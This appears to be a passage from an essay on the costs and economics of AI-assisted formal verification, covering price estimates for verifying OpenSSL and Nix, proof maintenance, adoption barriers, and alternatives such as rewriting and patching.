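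For larger jobs, Theorem and Anthropic estimate a cost of about $220,000 to verify OpenSSL, the cryptographic library, and $134 million to verify 95% of the machine code in Nix, a huge collection of Linux packages. The OpenSSL estimate comes to roughly $14 for each of the some 16,000 packages that depend on it. At Opus 5.5's price, $220,000 would buy 11 billion output tokens, a little under twice what the Fermat proof used, so the estimate is at least believable. The Nix estimate is a projection far beyond the software that anyone has verified so far. Theorem sells verification and Anthropic sells tokens, so buyers should treat both figures as sellers' estimates. They should also ask which property the price covers, because a proof that OpenSSL never crashes would be worth much less than a proof that nobody can read the traffic it encrypts.

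Model prices are falling quickly. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5, which was released earlier the same year. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the saving on typical work at 40%, which implies that the new model also uses about a quarter fewer tokens. The 40% figure is Anthropic's own and is not specific to proofs.

Leip separates the proof checker and the machine model, which a team builds and validates once, from the statements about a particular program. The first proof on a new processor therefore costs more than later ones, so the cost of verifying one library as part of a large project is a poor guide to the cost of verifying that library alone.

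### Reviewing what the proof relies on

As tokens get cheaper, people's time becomes the larger part of the cost. At $150 an hour, two reviewers who each spent 260 hours on the trusted lines behind the Signal proofs would cost $78,000, more than the estimated $60,000 for the tokens. Better provers don't reduce the cost of this review.

A team also can't save money by only skimming the specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports an audit by AI agents of CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can write verified programs in Lean. Each of its 161 tasks comes with a reference specification that the benchmark's creators had accepted. The audit found 80 of these specifications arguably wrong, even though they were short and written by people who knew the field. A tool server's specifications will usually be longer.

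Some projects avoid most of this work by using a general rule as the specification. Theorem's translations had to be equivalent to the originals, so one definition of "equivalent" served for all 1,276. The fuzz harnesses worked similarly. A team on a small budget should first look for a rule of this kind, for example that the program must never crash, must behave exactly like an older version, or must recover whatever it compressed.

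### Keeping the proof up to date

A proof covers one version of a program. Suppose the archive parser's developers enlarge its table from 1,000 entries to 2,000. In a proof about the source code, a few statements contain the old number and need correcting. In a proof about the compiled program, the change may also move thousands of instructions to new addresses, and every statement that uses an old address fails. Proof engineers limit these failures by stating positions relative to the start of a function instead of the start of the file.

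| Event | What needs redoing | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| A bug fix that leaves the specification alone | Proofs about the changed functions and whatever relies on them | An AI prover |
| A new feature | The specification and the proof | People, then an AI prover |
| A new compiler version | Any proof about the compiled program | An AI prover |
| A new version of the proof assistant | Proof files that it no longer accepts | An AI prover |
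| A new type of processor | The machine model and every proof that uses it | People, then an AI prover |

Leonardo de Moura created the SMT solver Z3 before he started Lean, and Lean's developers recall that proofs of whole programs with Z3 were too brittle, because minor edits to the code could break them. Adding one harmless line could make the solver take a different path and run out of time. A step-by-step proof in a proof assistant usually fails closer to the change, so a person or an AI prover can see what to repair.

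AI provers are well suited to repairing proofs, since the old proof is a detailed guide to the new one and the checker verifies the repair. Frequent repairs can still be expensive. If each monthly release invalidates 5% of a $220,000 proof, and repairs cost the same per line as the original, maintenance costs $132,000 a year. For a library that changes twice a year, it would cost $22,000. This difference is the best financial reason for starting with parsers of old, stable formats.

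A team that commissions 600,000 lines of proof that no person can read will need an AI prover to update them for as long as it wants the theorem to cover its current code. seL4's engineers can repair their own proofs by hand, but this team would have to start again if its supplier raised its prices or withdrew the model and no other prover could take over.

Checking time is a smaller burden, but it can tempt people to skip checks. Con-leche's speed on Lean's mathematical library suggests that it could recheck even a proof as long as the Fermat one in less than ten minutes, if the steps are no harder to check than the library's. Machine-code proofs may take much longer, and a busy project accepts many changes a day. Cryspen's build skipped slow modules to save time, and a false lemma remained in one of them. It is safer to recheck only the affected files after each change and everything each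 night, and to block a release if the nightly check fails.

The team should make an exception for urgent security fixes and release them at once, before repairing the proof. Once a fix is public, attackers can learn from it within hours, while repairing the proof may take days. When releasing the fix, the team should state which version the latest proof covers.

### Why verified software often goes unused

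Even a free, up-to-date proof protects only people who run the verified software. The early-2026 essay gives the example of miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections. Researchers developed it over ten years, but most applications kept using OpenSSL. miTLS offers programmers a different set of functions, so they would have had to rewrite their applications to use it. CompCert and seL4 are also still used mostly in specialised, safety-critical products.

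Some of the reasons are mundane. Mozilla hesitated to use the verified cryptographic library HACL* partly because its generated code did not match the style of the rest of Firefox. Verified code may need an unusual compiler or lack support for some platforms. Operators of water plants and hospitals are slow to install even urgent patches, and would be slower still to install a new kernel.

Speed is another obstacle. Programs compiled with CompCert can run more slowly than those compiled with other compilers, which use some aggressive optimisations that nobody has verified. But a proof can make code faster by showing that a risky optimisation is safe, as engineers at AWS have reported. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* gives a recent example, in which an AI agent from the company Harmonic repaired bugs in a C library for arithmetic on large numbers and proved that a faster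 version gives the same results as the original.

Verifying existing compiled programs, as the October project did, avoids most of these problems. As OpenNET points out, nobody has to rewrite the code in a language made for verification. Users keep the same functions, speed and build, and the only changes are some bug fixes.

The $14 share for each package that uses OpenSSL is trivial, but no one collects it. The maintainers would bear the whole cost and everyone else would benefit, so each user has a reason to wait for another to pay. Cheaper proofs make this easier to solve, because one cloud company or foundation could pay the $220,000 alone. The maintainers would still have to review patches and specifications, and outside money may not buy that work.

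### Rewriting and patching as alternatives

The same money could pay for a rewrite in a memory-safe language. Memory-safety bugs account for about 70% of vulnerabilities, according to the early-2026 essay, so a complete rewrite would remove most vulnerabilities without a proof. AI has made rewriting much cheaper too. Anthropic reports that one tester of Opus 5.5 migrated 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, a job that would have taken a team weeks. Anthropic does not say what the code did, or how anyone checked that it still did the same thing afterwards.

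A rewrite gets expensive when someone has to check that the new program behaves like the old one. A new archive parser, for example, may treat a malformed file differently, and an attacker may be able to exploit the difference. To prove the two versions equivalent, a verifier needs an exact mathematical description of the languages they are written in. Some old languages have no such description. COBOL, on which many banks and governments still depend, has so many dialects that researchers in the 1990s said their description covered only 40% of the language.

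Patching costs least at the start, but it never ends and it takes many people. In Anthropic's programme for scanning open-source software, outside security firms examine what Claude finds and privately notify the maintainers, who then get time to write a fix before the details become public (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). AI can report possible flaws much faster than these people can deal with them. Each patch removes one flaw but doesn't show how many remain.

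For most of the software around an agent, the sensible order is to patch known flaws now, write new components in a memory-safe language, and use proofs where a single remaining flaw would do serious harm. Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language also makes it easier to verify, because most memory errors no longer need a separate proof and the work can focus on what the program is supposed to do.

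### Hopeful and sceptical forecasts

Optimists start from the fact that a proof is harder to write than to check. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) argued that writing proofs is among the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense they invent and they can try again. He expected cheaper proofs to change the economics of verification completely. He also expected AI to increase demand for verification, since the code it writes has to be checked, and he would rather have the AI prove that code correct than have a person review it. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* applies the argument to security. If AI can automate proofs, defenders may no longer have to race to patch the next flaw. Galois has sold verification for many years, so this is also a forecast about its own market.

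Part of Kleppmann's prediction has come true. Keles thinks AI has made formal verification mainstream within a year, and guesses that it has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold. He sees this as both an achievement and a problem, because peer review can't keep up. He also expects verification to remain useful mainly for systems software such as databases, where a correct answer can be defined precisely. Cheaper verification won't help as much with user interfaces, because their quality is partly a matter of taste and a property has to be stated before it can be proved.

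In the late 1970s, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use it, and that proofs about programs would be too long and dull for anyone to read. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits their argument as more engineers search for verification tools. Gavran attributes this growing interest mainly to AI coding, which leaves people with programs they don't understand and makes correctness the next thing companies compete on. Proof checkers answer the old objection for proofs, but it still applies to specifications, because a specification is no safer until someone reads it.

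Hansen (2026), in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, wants verification everywhere but doubts that AI provers will achieve it. He calls the hope that engineers can get verified code without understanding the basics "pure cope". Engineers have to know that such proofs are possible before they will ask a model for one, and in his view the existing tools are too hard to use and have had little influence on the wider culture of programming. The October project partly answers this objection, because the libraries' developers had unknowingly written specifications in the form of fuzz harnesses. That doesn't help with new software that has no fuzz harness and nobody who thinks to ask for a proof.

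*Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness*, from Nethermind, a company that sells proofs, concludes that for most software, proving a system correct costs more than living with the uncertainty. A proof is worth buying if it costs less than the possible loss multiplied by the reduction in the probability of that loss. For a contract that could lose $128 million, as Balancer did, a $220,000 proof is worth buying if it lowers the chance of that loss by 0.2 percentage points. For a tool whose failure would cost at most $50,000, even a $7,000 proof has to lower the chance by 14 percentage points.

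AI makes proofs cheaper and flaws more likely to be found, so more software will be worth verifying each year, even if Nethermind is right about most software today. But a proof reduces the probability only of attacks that its theorem excludes, and attackers emptied Balancer's pools even though the pools already had proofs.
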